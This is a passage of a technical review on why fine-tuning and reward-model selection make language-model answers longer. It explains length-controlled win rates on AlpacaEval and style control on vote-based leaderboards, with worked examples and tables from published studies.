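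More recent studies have mostly looked at reasoning data, where the training answers are much longer. Xie and colleagues trained models on 15,000 maths solutions from OpenR1, a collection of DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces. With the standard loss, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B closely matched the length and tone of the data and wrote the longest responses of the versions compared. Versions with softer losses wrote moderate-length responses, as expected if such losses preserve more of the model's own habits. The extra length did not help this model, which averaged 19.7% accuracy with the standard loss and 39.0% with the loss weighted by its own probabilities.

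*π²* (2026), a study of reasoning over long documents, trained several models on traces with a median length of 1,480 tokens, and all of them wrote longer outputs afterward. A 4-billion-parameter model ended up with nearly the same distribution of output lengths as its 35-billion-parameter teacher. The outputs of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned on the same data, lengthened most at its low reasoning setting. At the high setting, the model took so long to answer that the researchers could not reliably measure its performance.

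Mistral AI saw the same effect while building a chat model. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) mixed different shares of long reasoning traces into the model's fine-tuning data. A larger share raised scores on science and maths benchmarks, but it also filled ordinary answers with internal monologue and backtracking. In their example, the model repeatedly interjects "Wait" while working through a number problem. The added length came with a real gain in ability, though the developers considered the style unnatural for general chat.

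The 3-billion-parameter reasoning model in the same series became too verbose after ordinary fine-tuning, repeating itself and producing answers that never ended. The developers reduced this by training it to match a stronger model's full next-token probabilities. These include the probability of stopping at every point in an answer, whereas a single training answer contains only one stopping point.

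Fine-tuning can also shorten answers. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to TriviaQA questions averaged 7.07 tokens before fine-tuning for the task and 4.66 after. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The standard deviation of answer length fell even more, from 4.30 to 1.61. Showing the original model a few short answers in the prompt reduced the average to 5.89 but left the standard deviation about the same, so its drop after fine-tuning seems to come from the change in weights.

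### LIMA and the limits of average length

The LIMA dataset is the clearest case in which longer training answers did not produce correspondingly longer outputs. It contains 1,000 examples, 750 from community forums and 250 written by hand. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca. LIMA's responses were more than twice as long, yet Llama-2-7B models trained on the two sets gave answers of similar length to 1,030 test instructions.

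Results on AlpacaEval 2.0 show how much the starting model matters. The table gives average output length in characters. AlpaGasus is the set of 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo rated highest.

| Training set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all 52,000 examples | 586 | 556 | 450 |
| AlpaGasus | 745 | 540 | 502 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest | 1,810 | 1,104 | 937 |
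| LIMA | 1,360 | 1,097 | 1,197 |

Models fine-tuned on the longest Alpaca examples produced outputs two to three times as long as models fine-tuned on all of Alpaca, so the length of the training examples clearly affects output length. But with the same 1,000 examples, Llama-2-7B's outputs were almost twice as long as Mistral-7B's. Compared with fine-tuning on the longest Alpaca examples, fine-tuning on LIMA made outputs 25% shorter for one model, 28% longer for another and about equal for the third.

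Part of the explanation may be that LIMA's forum questions call for long answers and most test instructions don't. A few very long forum answers could also raise the dataset's average length without much changing where the model usually stops.

Some of the output length comes from answers that fail to stop. Raising the output limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased the average output of Llama-2-7B trained on the longest Alpaca examples from 1,810 to 2,290 characters. Only answers that had hit the first limit could grow. At about four characters per token, each could gain at most about 8,000 characters, so at least 6% of the answers had hit that limit. These alone would account for more than a quarter of the original average.

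Output length can also fall during training. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on long Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rewritten, after an early stage the average output became shorter with further passes over the data. Perhaps the model was learning to end its answers more reliably. Xie and colleagues also found that some of the longest outputs from their base models, before fine-tuning, were rambling or repetitive text that never properly ended. Comparing only average lengths before and after fine-tuning can therefore hide two opposite changes: longer answers on most prompts and fewer answers that never end.

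### Three rounds of selection

When developers repeat rejection sampling, each round begins with the model from the last one. If that model writes longer answers, the next filter starts from longer candidates, and its own length shift comes on top. Using the earlier approximation for a single round,

new mean length = old mean length + transmission × ρ · σ_L · m_N.

In the earlier best-of-16 example, selection raised the average length from 200 tokens to about 242. If the fine-tuned model picks up the full increase each round and nothing else changes, the average reaches about 285 tokens after the second round and 327 after the third.

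This is probably too simple. Selection and fine-tuning can both make answers more alike, so the next filter has less variation in length to choose from. The correlation between length and score may also fall once answers are so long that the score no longer rises with length. The table assumes that both the variation and the correlation decline, and that transmission is 75%.

| Round | Mean length at start | Standard deviation | Correlation | Length shift in data | Growth of the model |
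|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 60 | 0.4 | +42 | +32 |
| 2 | 232 | 50 | 0.3 | +26 | +20 |
| 3 | 252 | 42 | 0.2 | +15 | +11 |

The model's answers end up averaging 263 tokens, with half the growth of the simpler calculation, and a fourth round would add little. But the spread could also increase, because long answers often vary more in length than short ones. If the standard deviation stays at 30% of the average length, the within-prompt correlation stays at 0.4, and the model picks up the full length shift in its training data, then growth compounds and the average reaches 356 tokens after the third round. A developer can find out which case applies by measuring the spread and the correlation again after each round.

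RAFT resembles the slow case. If its runs at temperature 0.85 took about as many rounds as those at 1.0, the average reply grew by less than one unit per round. Other surface features can spread much faster. In an earlier version of the experiment, the reward model mistakenly favoured emoji and the "#" symbol, and the language model soon began putting them in random places in its replies. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the diversity of the selected data fell quickly, and they removed the symbols or the affected samples before training.

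Mixing older data into each round limits the growth in length. Suppose half of each training set is the original 200-token answers and the other half is selected answers 42 tokens longer than the current model's average. If the model fully adopts the average length of its training set, its average rises to 221, 232 and 237 tokens over the first three rounds. It never exceeds 242 tokens, the average that a single round without mixing would produce.

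### What the theory proves

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied repeated selection mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setting, a model generates K outputs, a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward, and the next model fits the chosen outputs perfectly. For K = 2, the user's choice follows the Bradley-Terry model. Best-of-N selection is stricter because it always takes the output with the highest score.

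If K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by e^r and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the factor is e^(t·r). This is the same distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback would reach from the original model with a drift penalty of 1/t. Each additional round of selection therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

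((K − 1) / K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward the initial model can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, so it shrinks as the outputs come to have similar rewards. In the long run the variance goes to zero. If the initial model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the process converges to the initial distribution restricted to those outputs.

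The theorem is about the spread of rewards, which need not shrink together with the spread of lengths. Whether length stops growing depends mainly on whether the score stops rising with length. Suppose the score depends only on length and rises by one unit per 90 tokens, and lengths are normal with a standard deviation of 60. With very large K, every round adds 60² / 90 = 40 tokens to the average length and leaves the standard deviation at 60. Growth slows only when answers approach the token limit. If the score instead stops rising at 300 tokens, the process converges to the initial model's answers of 300 tokens or more. For a model that started at an average of 200, these average about 325 tokens.

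Ferbach and colleagues also considered training on a mixture of selected outputs and fixed reference data, such as human text or the initial model's outputs. They prove that the average of e^r stays above its starting value. They also bound how far the model can drift from the reference data if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set. With 16 candidates per prompt (K = 16), that limit is about 6%, far less than most rejection-sampling pipelines would use. The bound doesn't cover larger shares, though training with them may still be stable.

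Their experiments with small images illustrate how selection can change a feature that the score does not explicitly measure. They rewarded images that a classifier was confident about, whatever the class. Over ten rounds, the proportions of the ten classes became less even because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When selected images made up only a third of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose. Length could shift in the same way if a reward model meant to score quality gives long answers slightly higher scores. But the experiments did not involve language models, and the theory assumes complete transmission, so neither is a basis for predicting how fast a chat model's answers will lengthen.

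Later work weakens some of the reassuring results. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker made some of the choices in order to misalign the model, and a limited amount of real data did not prevent the misalignment.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled users whose preferences gradually shift toward whatever the current model produces. If the training data contains only selected outputs, the process can settle into many different end states, and an output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' preferences eventually crowds out the rest. If the data also includes enough reference data, the process reaches the same end state from any starting point. By analogy, if people get used to long answers because models keep writing them,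 a preference for length could persist even if it began as an accident of the first reward model.

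## How length-controlled comparisons work

When a length-biased reward model filters the fine-tuning data, it can give the trained model's longer answers higher scores, and a judge that also favours length can prefer them to a baseline's. Both results may come from the same preference for length, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. Suppose fine-tuning adds 40 tokens to a model's answers without improving them, and the added tokens raise the judge's score by 0.2 units. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the new model wins 55% of comparisons with the old one, which a developer who looked only at the raw win rate would mistake for progress.

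Researchers deal with this either by adjusting the judge's verdicts afterwards or by controlling the length of the answers that they compare.

### The AlpacaEval regression

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline (a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023) answer each one. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people in its data had shown a preference for longer answers similar to the judge's. When developers began competing on the public leaderboard, it became clear that they could raise their win rates by making answers longer.

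Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They treat length as a *mediator*: the choice of model affects the length of the answer, and the length affects the verdict. They want to remove this indirect effect and keep the direct effect of the model. With a fixed baseline, their logistic regression is

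P(model's answer preferred) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · γ_x).

- θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline.
- Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences across prompts. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this model.
- γ_x describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects the tested model's chances.

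The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. It is 0.76 for a length difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so a very large difference has only slightly more effect than a large one.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the regression to all models on the leaderboard together, with ψ fixed at 1, to estimate γ_x for every instruction.
2. Keep those values and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. A new model on the leaderboard then leaves the other models' results unchanged.
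3. Set the length term to zero, compute the predicted probability for every instruction, and average.

The result is

length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of σ(θ + ψ · γ_x).

If the instruction term is ignored, a model with θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8 whose answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. Its raw win rate is σ(0.41), or 60%. The controlled win rate, which leaves out the length term, is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the model beats the baseline only on the raw measure. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, the raw rate would be 64% and the controlled rate would still be 45%.

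The length-controlled figure can still be read as a win rate. A baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 45% against another, the second scores 55%. Dividing the win rate by length would not preserve these properties.

### How well it worked in 2024

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told several models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. If the measure ignored length, a model's score should change little between the two prompts.

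| Model | Raw, verbose | Raw, ordinary | Raw, concise | Controlled, verbose | Controlled, ordinary | Controlled, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23.2% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 18.2% |

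GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 percentage points, and its length-controlled rate by about 10. The adjustment removed nearly all of the variation for Mixtral, but only reduced it from 15 points to 12 for Claude 2.1. Claude's concise answers may really have been worse, or the regression may have removed only part of the length effect. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because prompting for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

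The adjustment moved some models a long way on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, against the baseline's 2,049, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral-based model that used best-of-16 sampling averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, so the two models went from 19 points apart to nearly tied.

Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Length control raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, which is encouraging but not conclusive, since the bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07. Arena's votes weren't adjusted for length, and its voters also have a length preference. A closer match with their votes suggests that the judge had favoured length more than people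 do. It doesn't show that the controlled rate is free of length effects, and a measure that removed them entirely might match these votes slightly less well.

The controlled rate is still used in 2026. For example, *C2* reported it alongside the raw rate for its experiment with eight candidates per prompt.

### Style control on vote-based leaderboards

Arena's organisers now make a similar adjustment to human votes. Arena ranks models by their Bradley-Terry strengths, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds the style of the two answers to the formula:

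P(A preferred to B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + c · z).

Here z stands for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, each with its own coefficient c. The ranking uses only the strengths. For length, z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts 17 times as much between answers of 20 and 40 tokens as between answers of 500 and 520, whereas the AlpacaEval regression counts both differences equally.

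Arena also differs from AlpacaEval in fitting one length coefficient for all models instead of one for each. A shared coefficient uses many more votes, so it is easier to estimate. But it assumes that an extra paragraph is worth the same whichever model wrote it, and a strong model's extra paragraph may well be more useful.

With all four features in the regression, the coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the others. If the rescaled length difference has a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is longer by that amount wins 56% of otherwise even contests. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. AlpacaEval's regression has length as its only style feature, so it may attribute part of the effect of formatting to length.

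The choice of features also affects the ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th with an adjustment for length alone, and to 18th with all four features. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th with an adjustment for length alone, but to 8th with an adjustment for formatting alone.

Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard has shown the unadjusted ranking by default since August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the regression for votes collected in a new way. One corrects for an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the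 earlier part of the conversation.

The style effects seem to last in ordinary text chats. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* finds the style coefficients fairly stable across votes from April to July 2025.

Scale AI uses a similar method for Showdown, a leaderboard based on votes by users of its own chat application. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that responses 2,000 tokens longer than the competing response won 67% of the time, and responses 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th place to 10th. The company also adjusts for formatting and for loading time, since users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

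These estimates are all observational. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression can't show how much of that answer's success comes from its length. LMSYS planned randomised trials to address this.

### Comparing answers of similar length

A simpler approach is to divide the comparisons into groups by length. Dubois and colleagues tested a *length-balanced* win rate, which averages the model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 700 of 805 prompts and wins 62% of those, but only 38% of the other 105. Its raw win rate is 59% and its balanced rate is 50%.

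This method requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it balances only which answer is longer, not by how much, so the difference may be 10 words or 500. The result can also depend heavily on a few prompts. In the example, 105 prompts determine half the result, which raises its standard error from 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

The table compares this measure with the study's three others. The length-normalised rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average difference in length. "Sensitivity to prompting" is how much the win rate varies, in relative terms, across concise, ordinary and verbose prompts. The last column is explained below.

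| Measure | Correlation with Arena | Sensitivity to prompting | Gain from cutting off answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

#### Length-matched pairs

Researchers can also keep only the comparisons in which the two answers are about equally long, but this discards a lot of data. In the earlier best-of-16 example, candidates averaged 200 tokens and selected answers 242, with a standard deviation of about 60. If a model trained on the selected answers fully adopts their lengths, only about 17% of its answers are within 20 tokens of the old model's answer to the same prompt. That leaves about 135 of 805 comparisons and raises the standard error from 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Similarly, Bell and colleagues' length-restricted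 comparison left only 62 pairs for one model.

Matching answers by length may also leave pairs that don't represent either model. If both answers are 220 tokens long, the new model has written less than it normally would and the old model more. The new model's answer may have little content, or the old model's may be padded.

#### Length limits in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts have no correct length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the answer will appear. The researchers therefore added a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt, they took answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, used the shortest as the baseline, and set the limit to its length. Any answer over the limit lost automatically. A judge that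 was not shown the limit compared the remaining answers with the baseline.

Under this rule, an answer can't win by being longer than the baseline. The judge's length bias may still count against shorter answers, which could disadvantage models whose answers stay far below the limit.

The resulting win rate combines answer quality with the ability to follow a limit. The baseline version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 46.1% of prompts and won 29.9% overall, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct exceeded it on only 10.2% and won 38.5%. Among answers within the limit, however, GPT-4 Turbo won about 55% and Llama about 43%. Llama therefore won more overall because it kept to the limit more often. The within-limit win rates cover different prompts for each model, so they are only a rough comparison of quality.

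Setting a length limit in advance has an advantage over adjusting for length afterwards, because each model can select what to leave out. But comparisons under a limit measure a different ability from answering an ordinary prompt. In 2026, *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* also put a length limit in its prompts, but to keep revisions short, not to compare models.

#### Raters who ignore length

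A researcher can also ask raters to disregard length. This keeps every comparison and needs no regression, but it depends on raters being able to separate an answer's length from its content. They may still, reasonably, give credit for an extra example. Arena and Showdown instead let users choose the answer they prefer and adjust for length afterward. In 2026, Bell and colleagues gave this kind of instruction to a language-model judge rather than to people.

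### Where the adjustment can go wrong

#### Extra length may be useful

The controlled win rate removes the whole estimated effect of length, whether or not the extra text helps the reader. If two thirds of the 0.8 length coefficient in the earlier example reflected information that readers would want, a fair adjustment would remove only the other third. The win rate would then be 55%, between the raw 60% and the controlled 45%. As long as the extra text has some value, but no more than the length coefficient implies, the fair win rate lies between the raw and controlled rates. Papers that report both are therefore more informative than those that report only the controlled rate.

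Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers had the same length. This may be the wrong comparison for a model that has learned to include a step it used to leave out.

#### Variation between prompts

The length coefficient is estimated from how a model's results vary with length across prompts, so it has the same problem as the pooled correlation. If a model writes long answers to history questions and is also good at history, the regression would attribute some of its skill to length and remove it from the score. The opposite can happen if a model writes long answers mainly on prompts it handles poorly. The instruction term only partly helps, because it uses one difficulty value per prompt for all models and so misses most of the variation specific to one model.

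Cutting answers short exploits this weakness. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Short answers nearly always lost and answers of normal length usually won, so the regression predicted that the model would do well if its answers were as long as the baseline's, giving a controlled rate of 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute results to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The length-balanced rate did far worse, probably because one of its two groups consisted of the few intact answers that were longer than the baseline's.

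#### When one model is always longer

If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate. Suppose every answer is at least three standard deviations longer, so that tanh is about 1 on every prompt, and the model wins 60% of the time. The data then determine only the sum of θ and φ, which must be about 0.4. A strength θ of −0.2 with a length coefficient φ of 0.6 fits and gives a controlled win rate of 45%, but a strength of 0.4 with a length coefficient of 0 also fits and gives 60%. The penalty on φ favours the second solution. This penalty protects against cut-off answers, but it may leave most of a length advantage in place when a model's answers are longer on every prompt.

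This should matter less when a developer compares a rejection-sampled model directly with the model it started from. An average increase of 42 tokens is about half a standard deviation of the length difference between two answers, so the new model's answer would still be shorter on roughly 30% of prompts. Repeated selection, long revisions or a baseline with a very different style could leave much less overlap between the two models' answer lengths.

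#### Changing the length instructions

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also tested whether developers could still influence the length-controlled win rate. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow length limits, then varied the limit in its prompts without changing the model's weights. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

The paper concludes that the controlled rate can still be manipulated. A developer could gain up to six points by trying several length instructions and reporting the best result. A difference of that size between two models is weak evidence that one is better, unless their developers put similar effort into choosing the length. The result doesn't show that length itself causes the variation, because a tight limit also forces a model to leave things out, and a good measure should penalise answers that omit too much.

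#### Small standard errors

The controlled rate can look more certain than it is. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), a study of training on preference pairs, reports standard errors of 0.77 percentage points for the controlled rate of its starting method and 1.46 for the raw rate. The controlled rate is probably steadier in part because the instruction term explains some of the variation between prompts. But the standard error covers only chance variation, and would be just as small if the regression misdescribed the effect of length.

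In the same study, an apparent improvement shows up in the controlled rate but barely in the raw rate. When the researchers changed the training loss to discourage long answers, the average length fell from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. The raw rate went from 42.29% to 42.37%, while the controlled rate rose from 41.88% to 44.27%.

Adjusting for length canncorrect a judge's other errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that language-model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

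### A control for filtered training data

The length-controlled win rate adjusts the final comparison for length, but it doesn't show what the reward model contributed to the training data. The selected answers may have improved the model because they were accurate and clear, or because they were longer and therefore more complete. To separate these explanations, a developer can train a second model on equally long answers that the reward model did not choose.

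The procedure starts with the candidates that the filter has already scored:

1. For each prompt, keep the top-scored answer as usual. These answers form the reward-selected dataset.
2. For the same prompts, pick one candidate each without looking at the scores, but with a preference for longer candidates that makes the average length equal to that of the first dataset.
3. Pick one candidate per prompt entirely at random, as in the control that Lambert suggests.
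4. Fine-tune the same starting model on each dataset with identical settings, and compare the three resulting models.

If step 2 pairs each top-scored answer with the candidate closest to it in length, the matched dataset ends up too short, because when the top-scored answer is the longest in its batch, every other candidate is shorter. Excluding the top-scored answer from the random draw also makes the control slightly worse than a random choice would be.

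A better method selects from all the candidates, with probability proportional to e^(λ · length). The developer increases λ until the average lengths match. In the best-of-16 example, where the top-scored answers are 42 tokens longer than average, λ is about 0.012 per token, so a candidate 60 tokens longer than another is about twice as likely to enter the dataset. If the filter lengthens answers more for some kinds of prompt than for others, the developer should match lengths separately for each kind. The spread of lengths should also match, since a few very long answers can raise the average without teaching the model to write longer answers in general.

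Suppose the model trained on random picks wins 50% of comparisons with the starting model, the one trained on length-matched picks wins 54%, and the one trained on top-scored picks wins 60%. Selecting by length alone would then account for 4 of the 10 points gained over random picks, and the other 6 would come from something else the reward model detects. With about 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so a developer would need more prompts, and preferably several training runs per dataset, to measure the split with any precision.

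Those 4 points may reflect a real advantage of the length-matched model over the randomly trained one, because longer candidates may contain more useful information. The control shows how much of the gain the developer could have had without a reward model. It does not measure whether readers benefit from the longer answers, which requires careful human ratings or tests of correctness.

Two models trained on data of equal length may still write answers of different lengths. For example, top-scored training answers may end properly more often than randomly picked ones, some of which may break off or repeat themselves. The developer should measure the length of both models' answers and compute a length-controlled win rate between them. Since the lengths should be close, the adjustment would be small and require little extrapolation.

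The same idea works for revisions. The control dataset would replace the accepted revisions with randomly chosen ones that add the same amount of text on average. If the models trained on the two datasets improve equally, the improvement comes from revising and not from the filter.

Several published experiments contain part of this control, but none of them compares top-scored answers with random answers of the same length to the same prompts. Singhal and colleagues' longest-of-eight test did not include fine-tuning. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, the Alpaca sets chosen by length and by rating contain different prompts, so comparing the models trained on them can't isolate what the ratings added. The RAFT experiments compared a model trained on reward-selected answers with the starting model and with a model trained using PPO.

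## How much of the measured quality gain is length

No published experiment includes the full length-matched control, so any estimate of how much of the gain comes from length has to draw on related experiments, whose results differ widely. When researchers used reinforcement learning against reward models in 2023, longer answers accounted for nearly all of the increase in reward on one task. But when they used a reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, 75% to 92% of the improvement in win rate remained after adjustment for length.

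### An early human comparison

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early paper to adjust human judgements for length. It trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first on human-written summaries and then with PPO against a reward model. The trained models wrote longer summaries. People preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% after adjustment for length. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and a supervised-only model of the same size.

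Some of that third probably comes from useful content. Human raters found that the trained models improved on every aspect of quality, most of all coverage, or how much of the post's important information the summary includes. Covering more usually takes more words. The summaries also had little room to get longer, because the researchers wanted them to be under 48 tokens. Chat answers have no such limit, so length could account for more of the gain there.

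### Reward gains at equal length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from PPO training remains when length is held roughly constant. They sorted answers from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide. They then calculated the rise in average reward within each bin and averaged these increases, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Dividing this average by the total increase in reward gives the share of the gain that doesn't come from a shift towards longer bins.

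Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 answers are short and score 0 on average, while the other 20 are long and average 1.0. The overall average is 0.2. After training, 20 answers are short and average 0.1, while 80 are long and average 1.1, so the overall average is 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but the average within each length bin rises by only 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from writing long answers more often.

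The results for the three tasks were:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bins | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain within bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Same share with a stronger drift penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The last row shows a check with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Standard PPO had lengthened answers on WebGPT and Stack so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. The stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share of the gain within bins was still low on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack's share was higher, possibly because its length limit left PPO less room to raise the reward by lengthening answers.

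This calculation splits the reward, which is not the same as quality. It attributes to length everything that tends to differ between short and long answers. If long answers scored higher because they were more complete, the shift towards long bins would be a real improvement.

Length should also account for a different share of the reward gain in best-of-N sampling. Under the normal approximation used earlier, the top-scored answer is on average m_N standard deviations above the mean in score and ρ · m_N standard deviations above it in length. The average answer of that length would score ρ² · m_N standard deviations above the mean, so length accounts for ρ² of the reward gain for any N. With Singhal and colleagues' within-prompt correlations, that share is 52% for WebGPT, 30% for Stack and 45% for RLCD, compared with 98%, 47% and 73% in their PPO runs, where answers could keep getting longer.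 With a correlation of 0.1, which is typical of the newer reward models, length would account for only 1% of the gain.

### Selecting and training for length alone

If length explains most of the reward gain, a reward that measures only length should work about as well as a learned one. Singhal and colleagues tested this with the longest-of-eight filter described earlier, and also by running PPO with the reward

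1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer is exactly L tokens long. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models simulating human annotators then compared each method's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per task. The table gives average length in tokens and the win rate.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
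| Longest of eight | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no drift penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| PPO, learned reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three tasks. With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so none of the differences between the two is meaningful. By this measure, the reward models added little beyond what a target length could provide.

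The simulated annotators seem to have rewarded more than extra words. On RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers gave an average length of 117 tokens and won 52% of comparisons, while PPO with the length-only reward averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. An annotator that only counted words would have preferred the longer answers. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty matters because it discourages repetitive text, so the model has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation, especially on RLCD, where answers grew to 163 tokens and won only 51% of comparisons.

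Another of their runs suggests that much of the extra length on WebGPT raised the reward without improving the answers. When they rescaled the reward during PPO, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230. The reward model scored these shorter answers 0.30 lower, but they won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones.

Keeping the longest of eight answers is the closest of these methods to rejection sampling, since it selects among finished answers. It increases length as much as choosing among eight candidates can, yet only the result on Stack differed significantly from 50%. If a reward-based filter helped only by favoring longer answers, we would expect its benefit to be small too. However, the researchers did not fine-tune a model on the longest answers, and such a model might do better than the selected answers. Any one of those answers may digress or repeat itself, but a model trained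 on thousands of them could learn what the good ones have in common.

### The 1,000 longest responses

*Long Is More for Alignment* provides the strongest evidence that long training answers can be valuable in themselves. Zhao and colleagues ranked Alpaca's 52,000 examples by response length, kept the longest 1,000 and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model won 46.3% of comparisons against a model trained on LIMA, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. It also beat models trained on all of Alpaca and on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rated highest. The results held with PaLM 2, a model from a different company, as the judge.

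GPT-3.5-Turbo had rated most of the long responses only 3.5 out of 5, below the 4.5 cutoff in the method used to select the highly rated set. Filtering at that cutoff would have discarded most of the examples that turned out to be more useful for training.

The researchers ran several tests to rule out a judge that simply liked long answers:

- They compared it with the longer answers that the two rival Alpaca models gave when blocked from stopping before 150 tokens. Both judges still preferred the model trained on long responses.
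- With Mistral-7B, they asked the model trained on all of Alpaca to write a set number of paragraphs. Its answers then averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the model trained on long responses, and still lost.
- They asked the Mistral model trained on long responses to use as few words as possible, and the one trained on highly rated examples to write more. The averages were 158 and 143 tokens, and the first model still won.
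- They collected 425 human judgements on 100 prompts and told the raters to ignore length. The Llama model trained on long responses won 71.0% against the one trained on all of Alpaca.

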